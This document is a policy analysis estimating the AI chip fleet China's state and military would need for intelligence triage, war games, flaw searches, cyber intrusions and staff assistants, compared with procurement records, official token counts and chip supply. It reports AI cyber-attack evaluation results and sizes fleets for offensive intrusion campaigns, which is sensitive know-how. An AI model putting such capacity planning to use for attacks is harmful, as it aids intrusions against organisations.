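In mid-2026, China's open models were about four or five months behind closed models on short cyber tasks, according to AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, a longer test with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it almost seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier when it was released. More chips might have got these models a little further, but AISI's results don't show whether they lacked the cyber skills or the ability to keep a long plan going.

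Real networks set limits that the ranges mostly leave out. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, does not penalise it for setting off alarms, and has usually tested it without active defenders. A real attacker might have to wait weeks for a way in, and running more agents against one target makes detection more likely. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in various targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% at evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws.

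A stock of newly found flaws also loses value as defenders patch them, but patching is often slow. Lohn told the US-China commission that some systems are hard to shut down for an update and that patches occasionally crash the computers they are meant to protect. Attackers can study a new patch to learn what it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. They can therefore benefit from flaws that defenders used their own chips to find.

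Against a single well-defended target, the hundredth chip probably adds much less than the first. A service with many weak targets can add more chips before the benefit of each extra one falls, because each new attempt is about as likely to succeed as the last.

### The load on defenders

Defending a whole economy takes far more computing power than attacking chosen parts of it. An attacker needs one way into each target, while a defender has to find and fix every serious weakness and check again whenever the software changes. Willison (April 2026), building on a point by the writer Drew Breunig, argues in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, a defender has to spend more tokens finding them than attackers will spend exploiting them.

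Suppose a million organisations each had an AI agent test their networks once a week, with a budget of 100 million tokens per test. At 50% utilisation, this would take about 71,000 chips with R1, or about 210,000 with a typical frontier model of 2026. An attacker that made one attempt of the same size each week against each of 500 chosen organisations would need about 35 chips with R1, or about 110 with the frontier model.

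The comparison is less lopsided for software that many organisations share. One search of OpenBSD can protect every user who installs the patches. Anthropic offered $100 million of Mythos credits to more than 40 organisations to look for flaws in the software they control, which would pay for at least 5,000 searches like the one on OpenBSD. But each organisation also has its own settings, old machines and private code, which nobody else can test for it. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

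## The total for state uses, checked against procurement records

### Adding up the uses

A state that wants to run triage, planning support and cyber operations at the same time needs enough chips for all three. The table shows how many Ascend 910Cs each workload needs in a low, a central and a high case, assuming the chips run R1 at 50% utilisation. It leaves out the defence of civilian networks, because private companies would do most of that on their own chips.

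| Use | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 47 (10 million documents a day) | 470 (100 million a day) | 4,700 (1 billion a day) |
| War games | 25 (1,000 a week) | 250 (10,000 a week) | 1,750 (10,000 in a day) |
| Searching 1,000 programs a year for flaws | 8 | 50 | 320 |
| Intrusions | 100 (30 at once) | 340 (100 at once) | 1,700 (500 at once) |
| Assistants for planners | 110 (1,000 planners) | 570 (5,000 planners) | 2,300 (20,000 planners) |
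| Total, with 10% added for spares | 320 | 1,850 | 11,800 |

The intrusion figures are based on 50% utilisation, so they are double the number of chips needed if every chip were always busy. For flaw searches, the published costs are consistent with anywhere from 8 to 320 chips. The central figure of 50 is about six times the low end and a sixth of the high end.

The central total would fill about five of Huawei's 384-chip systems. At an assumed 200,000 yuan per chip, including a share of the server and network, the chips would cost about 370 million yuan, or $51 million. Without the planners' assistants, the total falls to about 1,200 chips.

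Even the low case allows for about as many simultaneous intrusions as the Chinese campaign of 2025 had targets. The high case is unlikely because it requires every workload to be large at the same time. If triage alone grew, to a billion documents a day, the total would be about 6,500 chips.

Giving assistants to 100,000 staff instead of 5,000 planners raises the central total to about 13,800 chips if the staff use AI as heavily as Meta's employees do. If they used it only as much as Maven's users did on their busiest reported day, serving all 100,000 would take about 200 chips, and the total would be about 1,400. Estimating the size of the fleet therefore requires knowing how heavily staff use AI, as well as how many have access.

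Larger models multiply all of these totals:

| Case | R1 | 1.4 times as many chips | 3 times (typical frontier model of 2026) | 8 times (cautious upper figure) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 320 | 450 | 960 | 2,600 |
| Central | 1,850 | 2,600 | 5,500 | 14,800 |
| High | 11,800 | 16,600 | 35,500 | 95,000 |
| Central, with 100,000 staff | 13,800 | 19,300 | 41,000 | 110,000 |

For cyber operations R1 is out of date, so its column is mainly useful as a baseline. States can use newer open models. In the foreword to a November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China write that an American developer tested Zhipu's latest open model in September and found that it could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The best single estimate for the narrow uses is therefore about 5,500 chips, the central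 case with a typical frontier model. If the state kept R1 for triage and used the larger model for everything else, it would need about 4,500.

### What moves the total most

The next table starts from the central total of 1,850 chips with R1 and changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Total chips |
| --- | --- |
| Cyber agents reread 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, with no caching | 16,400 |
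| The same, with 90% of the input cached | 8,000 |
| A model that needs 8 times as many chips | 14,800 |
| 100,000 staff at Meta's rate instead of 5,000 planners | 13,800 |
| 5,000 planners, each using as much as Apple allows some engineers | 16,900 |
| Small isolated sites, at half speed and 25% utilisation | 7,400 |
| 4,000 tokens per document in triage instead of 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 40% utilisation | 2,300 |
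| 70% utilisation | 1,300 |

Model size and staff use each raise the total about sevenfold or eightfold, and their effects multiply. A state that gave 100,000 heavy users a model at the upper end of the size range would need 110,000 chips, 60 times the starting figure.

How much each person uses can matter as much as the number of people. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At the price of Kimi K2.6, that buys about 25 million output tokens, 25 times Meta's average. Few planners would get near this ceiling for software engineers. The conversion from dollars to tokens also assumes that 80% of the input is cached. If the planners' input were cached at the same rate, the total would be about 9,900 chips instead of 16,900.

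The figures for long inputs are the least certain in the table. They assume that the 910C slows down on long inputs as much as Nvidia's chips do in Epoch AI's estimates. Agents can realistically have histories of 128,000 tokens, but heavy caching is also realistic. In DeepSeek's live service, more than 97% of input tokens were already in the cache. At that rate, only about 3,600 of the 128,000 tokens would be new, fewer than the 8,000 in the baseline. A service with good caching might need few extra chips for long histories, while one that could not store its caches would need thousands more.

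Utilisation matters much less over its plausible range. Better scheduling could at most halve the number of chips needed, by raising utilisation from 50% to 100%. Splitting the fleet into small isolated sites would quadruple the total.

### What the Chinese military has asked for

No public document gives the size of the Chinese military's AI fleet. But the military publishes notices for many of its purchases, and researchers have collected thousands of them.

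Some of the most recent procurement notices appear in the two House committees' joint report, published on 20 November 2026. The press release announcing it, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), describes an inquiry into why American companies adopt Chinese models. Military purchasing was a side issue, but the investigators compared military notices with documents from American companies that use some of the same model families. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of the report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes several of the notices. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick based on thousands of procurement documents, describes others.

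| Notice | What the military wanted | Closest use | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on an office network | Staff assistants | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber range that works with DeepSeek | Cyber operations | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek for translation, extracting key information and comparing images | Triage | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system that can run Qwen and DeepSeek | Planning support | IANS |
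| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax on a network without internet access | Software and agents | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records | Staff assistants | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber range | Cyber operations | IANS |

The procurement notices match the uses in the estimate fairly well. They suggest that the military wants AI for ordinary office work as well as the narrow uses. The cyber ranges are training environments, and according to IANS the committees named no real operation that relied on DeepSeek.

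The military sought "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in both the March 2025 and July 2026 notices. The notices may concern two ranges, or one project that the military advertised again after a delay. This problem recurs when estimating a fleet's size by counting notices, because a single purchase can produce a statement of intent, a tender and an award.

None of these descriptions includes a number of chips, but the memory needed to hold the models sets a rough minimum for the May notice. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. At 8 bits per parameter, V4-Pro needs two servers of eight 910Cs each. Kimi K3 needs four, because three would hold the model but leave almost no room for its cache. If the Qwen and MiniMax models each fit on one server, the network needs 64 chips to keep all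 four models loaded, even with hardly any users. Smaller versions of the same models, or 4-bit weights, would need far fewer.

When the notices specify hardware, the amounts are often small. McFaul and Bresnick describe a military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. The laboratory wanted to use two language models to help simulate how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Sixteen H100s are equivalent to about eighteen 910Cs, by Huawei's comparison of the two chips. The language models have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, and need so little memory that the laboratory could have run several copies of each on the chips it requested.

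Another unit asked in July 2024 for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose operator could also supply Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. If these are hours on ordinary processor cores, as the term usually means, the request equals about 1,100 cores running for a year, or about eighteen 64-core servers. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They cite these requests to argue for tighter controls, but state that the documents cannot show how many American chips the military uses.

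### Converting tenders into chips

The largest public count of military chip requests comes from WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced a study of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. About 500 of the records show military units trying to obtain Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*, citing The New York Times.

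A procurement record can cover anything from one workstation to a whole cluster. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a 2022 contract in which a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing paid 2.56 million yuan for construction work on a facility. The items the contractor had to deliver included four Nvidia workstations. In another contract, a unit in Guangdong ordered accelerators for 780,000 yuan.

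At the other end of the range, the National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, awarded the distributor Digital China a 396 million yuan contract for a cluster of 474 nodes. WireScreen's announcement does not give the number of accelerators. If each node held eight, the cluster had about 3,800. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so 3,800 A100s would match about 1,600 Ascend 910Cs. The price was about 835,000 yuan per node, which may mean the nodes held fewer or older chips.

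That contract cost slightly more than the assumed price of the entire central fleet running R1. A military that can make one purchase that large can afford the narrow uses, and it could buy the whole R1 fleet while leaving only one or two procurement records.

The 540 records allow only a crude estimate of the total. If each record was a request for one server with eight chips, they add up to about 4,300 chips over seven years. If all of those were A100s, they would match about 1,800 Ascend 910Cs. This is close to the central estimate only by chance, because eight chips per record is a guess. Two chips per record would give the equivalent of about 450 910Cs, and 32 would give about 7,200.

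Nvidia disputes the significance of the records, and its spokesperson told The Wire China that the military was getting "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". The records cannot confirm or rule out that figure because they do not show whether the controlled chips arrived, and WireScreen found failed tenders and supplier shortages. But the four export-restricted models appear more than 300 times in total, so Nvidia's figure could be right only if most of those purchase attempts failed or yielded very few chips.

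Another Nvidia spokesperson told The New York Times that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips. That is a reasonable number for training a frontier model or serving one to a large number of people, but not for running one for a few thousand specialists. A purchase of 100 chips is a thousandth of Nvidia's figure and about 5% of the central R1 fleet.

Many of the chips in the records probably do work that doesn't need a language model. WireScreen found a cyber unit that wanted A100-class servers to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Tom's Hardware mentions units that simulate nuclear explosions. Even a complete list of deliveries would therefore overstate the number of chips available to run a language model.

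### What the records miss

The most obvious gap in the procurement records is secret purchases. Probasco and colleagues reviewed more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024, none of them classified, and found none for major weapons systems. The documents have since gone offline. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the military was experimenting. A full fleet of AI chips for a signals intelligence service would be more sensitive than most of these projects and less likely to appear on a public website. Reviews of military purchasing also leave out the Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency that does much of China's hacking.

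The House committees found hints of a relationship between the military and Zhipu that does not appear in any tender. According to IANS, people associated with a bureau of the military's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is understood to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the two sides discussed. Their report also has a classified annex, so the public version omits some of what they know.

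Renting chips leaves fewer traces than buying them. WireScreen describes a 20 million yuan contract in which the military's logistics force bought machine-hours on graphics processors from Paratera, a commercial computing provider. At an assumed 10 yuan an hour, that pays for 2 million hours, or about 230 chips for a year. The military sends its jobs to chips in a civilian data centre, so no chips are shipped to a military address. Paratera's other customers can use the same chips when the military doesn't need them.

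When military and civilian work share data centres, it is less clear which chips count as a military fleet. A commercial provider with 50,000 chips could reserve a tenth of them for the state during a crisis, which would nearly cover the central estimate for a frontier model. Security rules would keep some work on isolated networks. Triage of public news and social media would be easier to move to a civilian data centre than work with stolen files or war plans.

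A search for Nvidia's product names is even less likely to find domestic chips. The Jamestown Foundation gives the example of 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi that builds its computing equipment mainly on Huawei's processors and Ascend chips. It reports that the company has defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan. At 200,000 yuan per chip, 50 million yuan would buy about 250 chips. These contracts are better evidence about a domestic fleet than requests for A100s, but they are public for only a few companies.

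Other evidence also points to domestic chips but gives no quantity. McFaul and Bresnick found that many notices require domestic technology. Reuters reviewed notices and patents itself and found that military affiliates sought Huawei's chips and, in some cases, used them (Taipei Times, 2025). It could not verify all of the tenders that Jamestown's researchers had seen.

A server's "domestic" label can also be misleading. Procurement records frequently disguised American accelerators as part of domestic systems, according to the WireScreen study *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026). Military units bought servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur and had Nvidia chips put inside. Counting chips by server brand would therefore overstate the number of domestic ones, and searching for Nvidia's product names would miss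 some of the American ones.

Costello traced 374 companies that took part in these purchases, some of them shell companies. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where McFaul and Bresnick work, found in 2025 that research institutions without well-documented defence links also win contracts to supply the military with AI products. Chips in these institutions' laboratories would look civilian even when used for a military customer.

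Research on smuggled chips has a similar problem. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, concludes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips. It covered six months of government records and counted only chips that documents named explicitly.

The records show that the military wants these uses, but they don't show whether a fleet has 500 chips or 5,000. Buying a much larger fleet would be harder to conceal. Serving 100,000 staff with a typical frontier model would take about 41,000 chips, or 8 billion yuan of hardware at the assumed price. That is about twenty times the largest contract WireScreen found. The lack of a contract that large is modest evidence that the military has not openly bought such a fleet, though it could still rent one.

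### An outside guess

The only published figure for this kind of use as a whole is in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's demand for computing, which puts government surveillance, military-adjacent applications and industrial systems together at 45,000 H100-equivalents. The author is less confident in this number than in any other in the estimate, because military use leaves almost no public trace and video surveillance is hard to model.

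The figure counts chips running at a given moment, so dividing it by ChinaTalk's utilisation of 55% gives the number installed, about 82,000 H100-equivalents. An Ascend 910C has 76% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the same capacity takes about 108,000 910Cs. If Huawei's measured 90% is a better guide than the 76%, it takes about 91,000.

Cunningham provides a check on the conversion by equating 16,000 Ascend 910Cs with 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a higher numerical precision. A Blackwell chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at that precision, so one 910C is worth 0.7 to 0.8 of an H100. The conversion is much less uncertain than the 45,000 figure.

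The central estimate for the narrow uses with a typical frontier model is 5,500 chips, about 5% of the 108,000 in ChinaTalk's category. With 100,000 staff, the estimate rises to 41,000, or nearly 40%. Both fit, but the category is so broad that almost any estimate for the military would. The total is slight evidence against the most extreme combination, a very large model for 100,000 heavy users, because that would use all 108,000 chips and leave none for cameras or factories.

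Video probably makes up most of the category. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras. Even if the whole 45,000 went to them, each running 910C would have to cover about 11,000 cameras. A 910C running R1 could process one frame a second from only about six cameras. The surveillance in ChinaTalk's figure must therefore rely on much smaller models, with chips in or near the cameras doing much of the processing.

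ChinaTalk does not split the category between the military and other uses. If surveillance and industry took 90% of it, the military would have about 11,000 installed 910Cs, twice the central estimate for a frontier model. If they took 99%, the military would have about 1,100, enough to meet the low estimate for such a model but not the central one. ChinaTalk counts training separately, including training by five state and military-adjacent organisations, so any chips those organisations use to build their own models would be in addition to those in this category.

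## Economy-wide deployment and China's chip supply

ChinaTalk assigns 45,000 H100-equivalents to surveillance, military and industrial systems, about a fifth of its estimate for all AI inference in China. Most of the rest goes to companies and consumers, whose use of AI has been growing several-fold a year.

### How many chips China's AI use takes

In an April 2026 demand estimate for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino listed the main uses of AI in China, estimated how many chips each one uses, and got a total of 237,000 H100-equivalents running at any moment. Businesses that send requests to models from their own software account for the largest share, about 50,000. Recommendation systems on apps such as Douyin and Taobao use 30,000. The 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 chips in total.

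Corvino then works up from the chips that are running to all the chips China has:

| Step | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips running inference | Sum of all uses | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for inference | Divide by 55% utilisation | 431,000 |
| With training chips | Add 128,000 | 558,000 |
| All chips | Divide by 20% utilisation of the whole fleet | 2.8 million |

The training figure starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Corvino raises this by half, because Chinese developers have reasons to understate how much computing they use, and then estimates how many models all the country's developers train in a year. The result is 298 million chip-hours, or about 70 runs the size of V3 at the raised figure. If training chips work for four months a year at 80% utilisation, the country needs 128,000 of them.

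For the end of 2026, Corvino multiplies inference by two, five or ten and leaves training unchanged. A fivefold increase, roughly the yearly growth in global token use, brings the total to about 11 million H100-equivalents. Doubling inference gives about 5 million, and a tenfold increase, which Corvino thinks is unlikely by then, gives about 22 million.

The last step is the weakest. The total falls from 2.8 million to 1.9 million if China uses 30% of its whole fleet at a given moment, and rises to 5.6 million if it uses 10%. This step also counts some idle time twice. The subtotal of 558,000 is therefore a better guide to what the work requires, and it would rise to 2.3 million if inference grew fivefold.

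The article is also inconsistent about how fast a chip processes tokens. For casual users, it implies that one H100 processes about 12.5 million tokens an hour, which is close to the rate of a fully loaded 910C running R1. For business customers, it assumes 0.8 million, about a sixteenth as many. Businesses may use larger models and longer documents, but that probably explains only part of the difference. At the faster rate, business customers would need about 3,200 chips instead of 50,000.

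Corvino says the business figure is also uncertain because it assumes that Chinese companies use about 40% as much AI as American ones, and neither side discloses much. Corvino thinks the true number could be anywhere from 20,000 to 70,000.

An estimate of this kind also leaves out the work people would have done with more chips, which could be a lot. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models, slightly more than ChinaTalk's figure of 431,000 for all of China.

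### The official token count

The Chinese government publishes the number of tokens that models in China process each day, which avoids some of this guesswork. The National Data Administration put it at 100 billion in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026).

观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026) gives two figures for China's daily token usage in June 2026: 175 trillion for the core of the industry that officials monitor, and 500 trillion for a broader count. The larger number has become standard. It appears in 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's main newspaper about an industry ministry plan, and in English in TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

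No newer figure had replaced it by late 2026. On 17 November, 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) cited state television for a daily average of "above 500 trillion" tokens. Ten days earlier, 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026) still used the March figure, from a press conference for the World Internet Conference.

The fleet formula converts these counts into Ascend 910Cs. The table assumes that every token goes through R1 at 50% utilisation, first with eight new input tokens per output token, and then with 25 input tokens per output token and 90% of the input cached:

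| Tokens per day | 910Cs, 8 to 1, no caching | 910Cs, 25 to 1, 90% cached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 trillion (March 2026) | 700,000 | 310,000 |
| 175 trillion (June, monitored core) | 870,000 | 380,000 |
| 500 trillion (June, broad count) | 2.5 million | 1.1 million |

The March figure is the fairest to compare with ChinaTalk's estimate, which came out the following month. Without caching, 700,000 910Cs equal about 530,000 H100s by peak speed, compared with ChinaTalk's 431,000. With caching, the figure falls to about 230,000. ChinaTalk also includes work that produces no tokens, such as recommendations, so the two estimates agree only roughly.

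The broad count is much harder to convert into a number of chips, because the result depends on how many of the tokens come from a cache. DeepSeek's live service on the Ascend 950DT read almost all of its input from a cache. At that service's input speed, about 12,500 chips at 50% utilisation could read 500 trillion tokens a day, although generating the answers would take more chips. DeepSeek was running a small model, and few services reuse so much of their input. Still, the same official count could mean tens of thousands of chips or millions.

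The count also depends on which tokens a company includes. ByteDance reports 180 trillion tokens a day, but 虎嗅网's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean it has 36% of the national total. One company's broad and narrow counts can differ almost fourfold.

The same article describes a pre-release test of Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, in which developers on OpenRouter used more than 23 trillion tokens in under a week. Zhipu says the model ran entirely on domestic chips. At R1's speed, that would take at least 16,000 910Cs. Another platform, OpenCode, advertised capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. That would take about 500,000 910Cs running R1, far more than Zhipu is likely to have, so the model must need much less compute per token than R1, or most of the tokens must have been cached.

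The choice of count also affects the growth rate. If the earlier figures belong to the same series, the monitored core grew from 100 trillion to 175 trillion in the first half of 2026, which is about threefold a year. Comparing the 100 trillion with the broad count of 500 trillion gives 25-fold a year, probably largely because of the change in what officials count. ChinaTalk's fivefold case is closer to the lower rate.

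Agents account for much of the real growth. According to 观察者网, a simple question and answer uses about 1,000 tokens, while a coding agent that runs all day uses about 7 million. One 910C running R1 could serve about 29 such agents, or about 200,000 people who each ask one simple question a day.

The state's share is tiny by either count. Triaging 100 million documents a day, for example, uses 105 billion tokens, which is 0.06% of the monitored core and 0.02% of the broad count.

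### If 200 million people used AI heavily

Current use is a poor guide to how much AI an economy could use. Suppose 200 million people, a little over a quarter of China's workforce, used AI as heavily as Meta's employees do, each using 1 million output tokens and 25 million input tokens a day. They would need about 23 million 910Cs running R1 at Huawei's measured speeds, or 20 million at its projected reading speed.

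That is about 2,000 times the fleet for 100,000 staff, because there are 2,000 times as many users. It is about 11,000 times the central estimate of 1,850 chips for the state's narrow uses. The example illustrates scale and is not a forecast. Nobody knows whether so many people would find a use for a million tokens a day, or what a token will cost to produce by then.

Epoch AI gives two estimates for judging the million-token figure. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a day's work. A million tokens is therefore well above what it would take to match a person's thoughts word for word, but at the low end of what it might take to do a day of their work.

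| Assumption | 910Cs with R1 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million output tokens each, 25 to 1 | 23 million |
| The same, with 80% of the input cached | 13 million |
| 1 million output tokens each, 8 to 1 | 9 million |
| 240,000 output tokens each, 25 to 1 | 5.5 million |
| 8 million output tokens each, 25 to 1 | 180 million |
| 1 million each, with four fifths of the tokens on a model a tenth the size | 6.4 million |

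A typical frontier model of 2026 would triple all the numbers in the table. Even the smallest is about 3,000 times the central state fleet.

The 20 million chips would equal about 15 million H100s. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI estimates that the leading designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide. The workers would process about 5,200 trillion tokens a day, ten times the broad count for June. China would reach that level in about a year and a half if use grew fivefold a year from the broad count, or in about three years if use grew threefold a year from the monitored core.

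Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and chips worth 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 kilowatts per 910C. At that rate, twenty million chips would draw 32 gigawatts, or about 280 billion kilowatt-hours a year, excluding cooling. China's internet data services had used just over 60 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026 by mid-September, according to 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026).

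### The chips China already has

The day before Corvino's article, ChinaTalk published an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, who counted chips instead of workloads:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
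| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria and Corvino arrived at almost the same total without comparing their work until they had finished. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Corvino's total ranges from 1.9 to 5.6 million depending on one guess about utilisation. Both say that their errors might happen to cancel out, or that the true number could be very different.

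Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic total. Zakaria counts about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to 499,000 H100s, and 600,000 of the older 910Bs, equivalent to 202,000. Alibaba's chip company T-Head comes next with 470,000 much weaker chips, equivalent to about 70,000 H100s. Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and five smaller companies make up the rest.

Measured by peak speed, all these domestic chips together equal about 1.2 million 910Cs, and Huawei's alone equal about 910,000. A state that wants to serve a frontier model may be safer using the smaller figure, because there is less public evidence of how well the other companies' chips serve such models.

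The table understates how useful the imported chips are for inference. About 1.5 million of them are H20s, which have slow arithmetic but fast memory. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although Zakaria thinks one H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving models. In the V4-Pro comparison described earlier, an H20 generated tokens about four fifths as fast as a 910C would. If that ratio held generally, China's H20s could generate about as many tokens as 1.2 million 910Cs. H20s aren't domestic chips, but a company that uses them to serve customers needs fewer Huawei chips.

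Chinese officials publish their own total for AI computing capacity. A reader of Zakaria's article cited a government speech that put it at 1,590 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second) at the end of 2025. The industry ministry gave 2,185 exaFLOPS for the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), and 每经网 reports 2,450 for the end of July.

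Chinese totals usually refer to 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 0.001 exaFLOPS at that precision, so the official totals equal about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 2.5 million by July. Zakaria's first three rows, which exclude chips abroad, add up to 1.8 million. These estimates are close enough to suggest his count of the chips inside China is about right, unless the officials used a different precision.

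Xinhua also reports that China's computing facilities were 71.4% utilised, far above the 20% in Corvino's last step. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because a data centre could count a rented chip as in use even if the customer leaves it idle, and the official rate may cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

### Dies from Taiwan

A large part of Huawei's chip stock depended on dies from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that Huawei can't easily use again. The chips count as domestic here because Huawei designed them. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, explain that TSMC officially made these dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo. Engineers who took apart a Huawei chip then found that its dies matched those made for Sophgo. TSMC, which maintains that it followed the rules, stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the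 matter to the authorities.

Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of more than 2 million TSMC dies, which Huawei obtained through shell companies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number above 2.9 million. A 910B contains one die and a 910C two, so the 1.25 million chips in Zakaria's count contain about 1.9 million dies. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made some of these, although either estimate of TSMC's supply would cover them all, so some of TSMC's dies must have failed during assembly or gone into storage.

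Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by about mid-2026. Since then, Huawei has presumably had to rely mainly on SMIC, which produces more defective dies than TSMC. Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields of below 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC. Huawei's chip shipments in 2024 and 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how many chips it can make from now on.

Even that number is disputed. Blablová and Rahman report 200,000 Ascend 910Bs for 2024 and a target of 400,000 Ascend chips for 2025. Patel and colleagues consider the widely reported figure of 200,000 much too low. They count 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Zakaria's numbers are close to theirs. If the lower figures are right, Huawei's stock is about half as large as Zakaria thinks.

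### How many chips Huawei makes in a year

Forecasts of Huawei's 910C production in 2026 have varied widely. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted 250,000 to 300,000 chips, because they expected China to run short of high-bandwidth memory. The same month, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000, in a story that IEEE ComSoc cites on its technology blog.

Huawei has since moved on to the Ascend 950 series. Shortages of memory and other parts could limit production of the 950DT, its more powerful version for large models, to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026. This is the best recent figure, and it comes from another Bloomberg report, which Outlook Business summarises in *DeepSeek bets on 160000 Huawei chips to power AI push*. Huawei has to divide these chips between Chinese customers and a few buyers abroad.

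The same report describes the largest known order, from DeepSeek, which plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. If Huawei makes 200,000 of the chips a year, this order would take 80% of a year's production. Bloomberg's sources expect Huawei to need more than a year to fill it. DeepSeek has asked Chinese officials to encourage Huawei to deliver faster, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*.

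DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) stresses that this is a reported plan, not a finished deployment, and that the chips would fill only part of the site. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed the plan. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site is in Ulanqab, has a power capacity of about 1 gigawatt, and could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. Slow chip delivery might delay DeepSeek less than it seems, since the building isn't ready either.

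DeepSeek also has to compete with much larger companies. Liu reported in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips before DeepSeek released V4. After the release, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent approached Huawei about new orders, according to The Manila Times' *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026).

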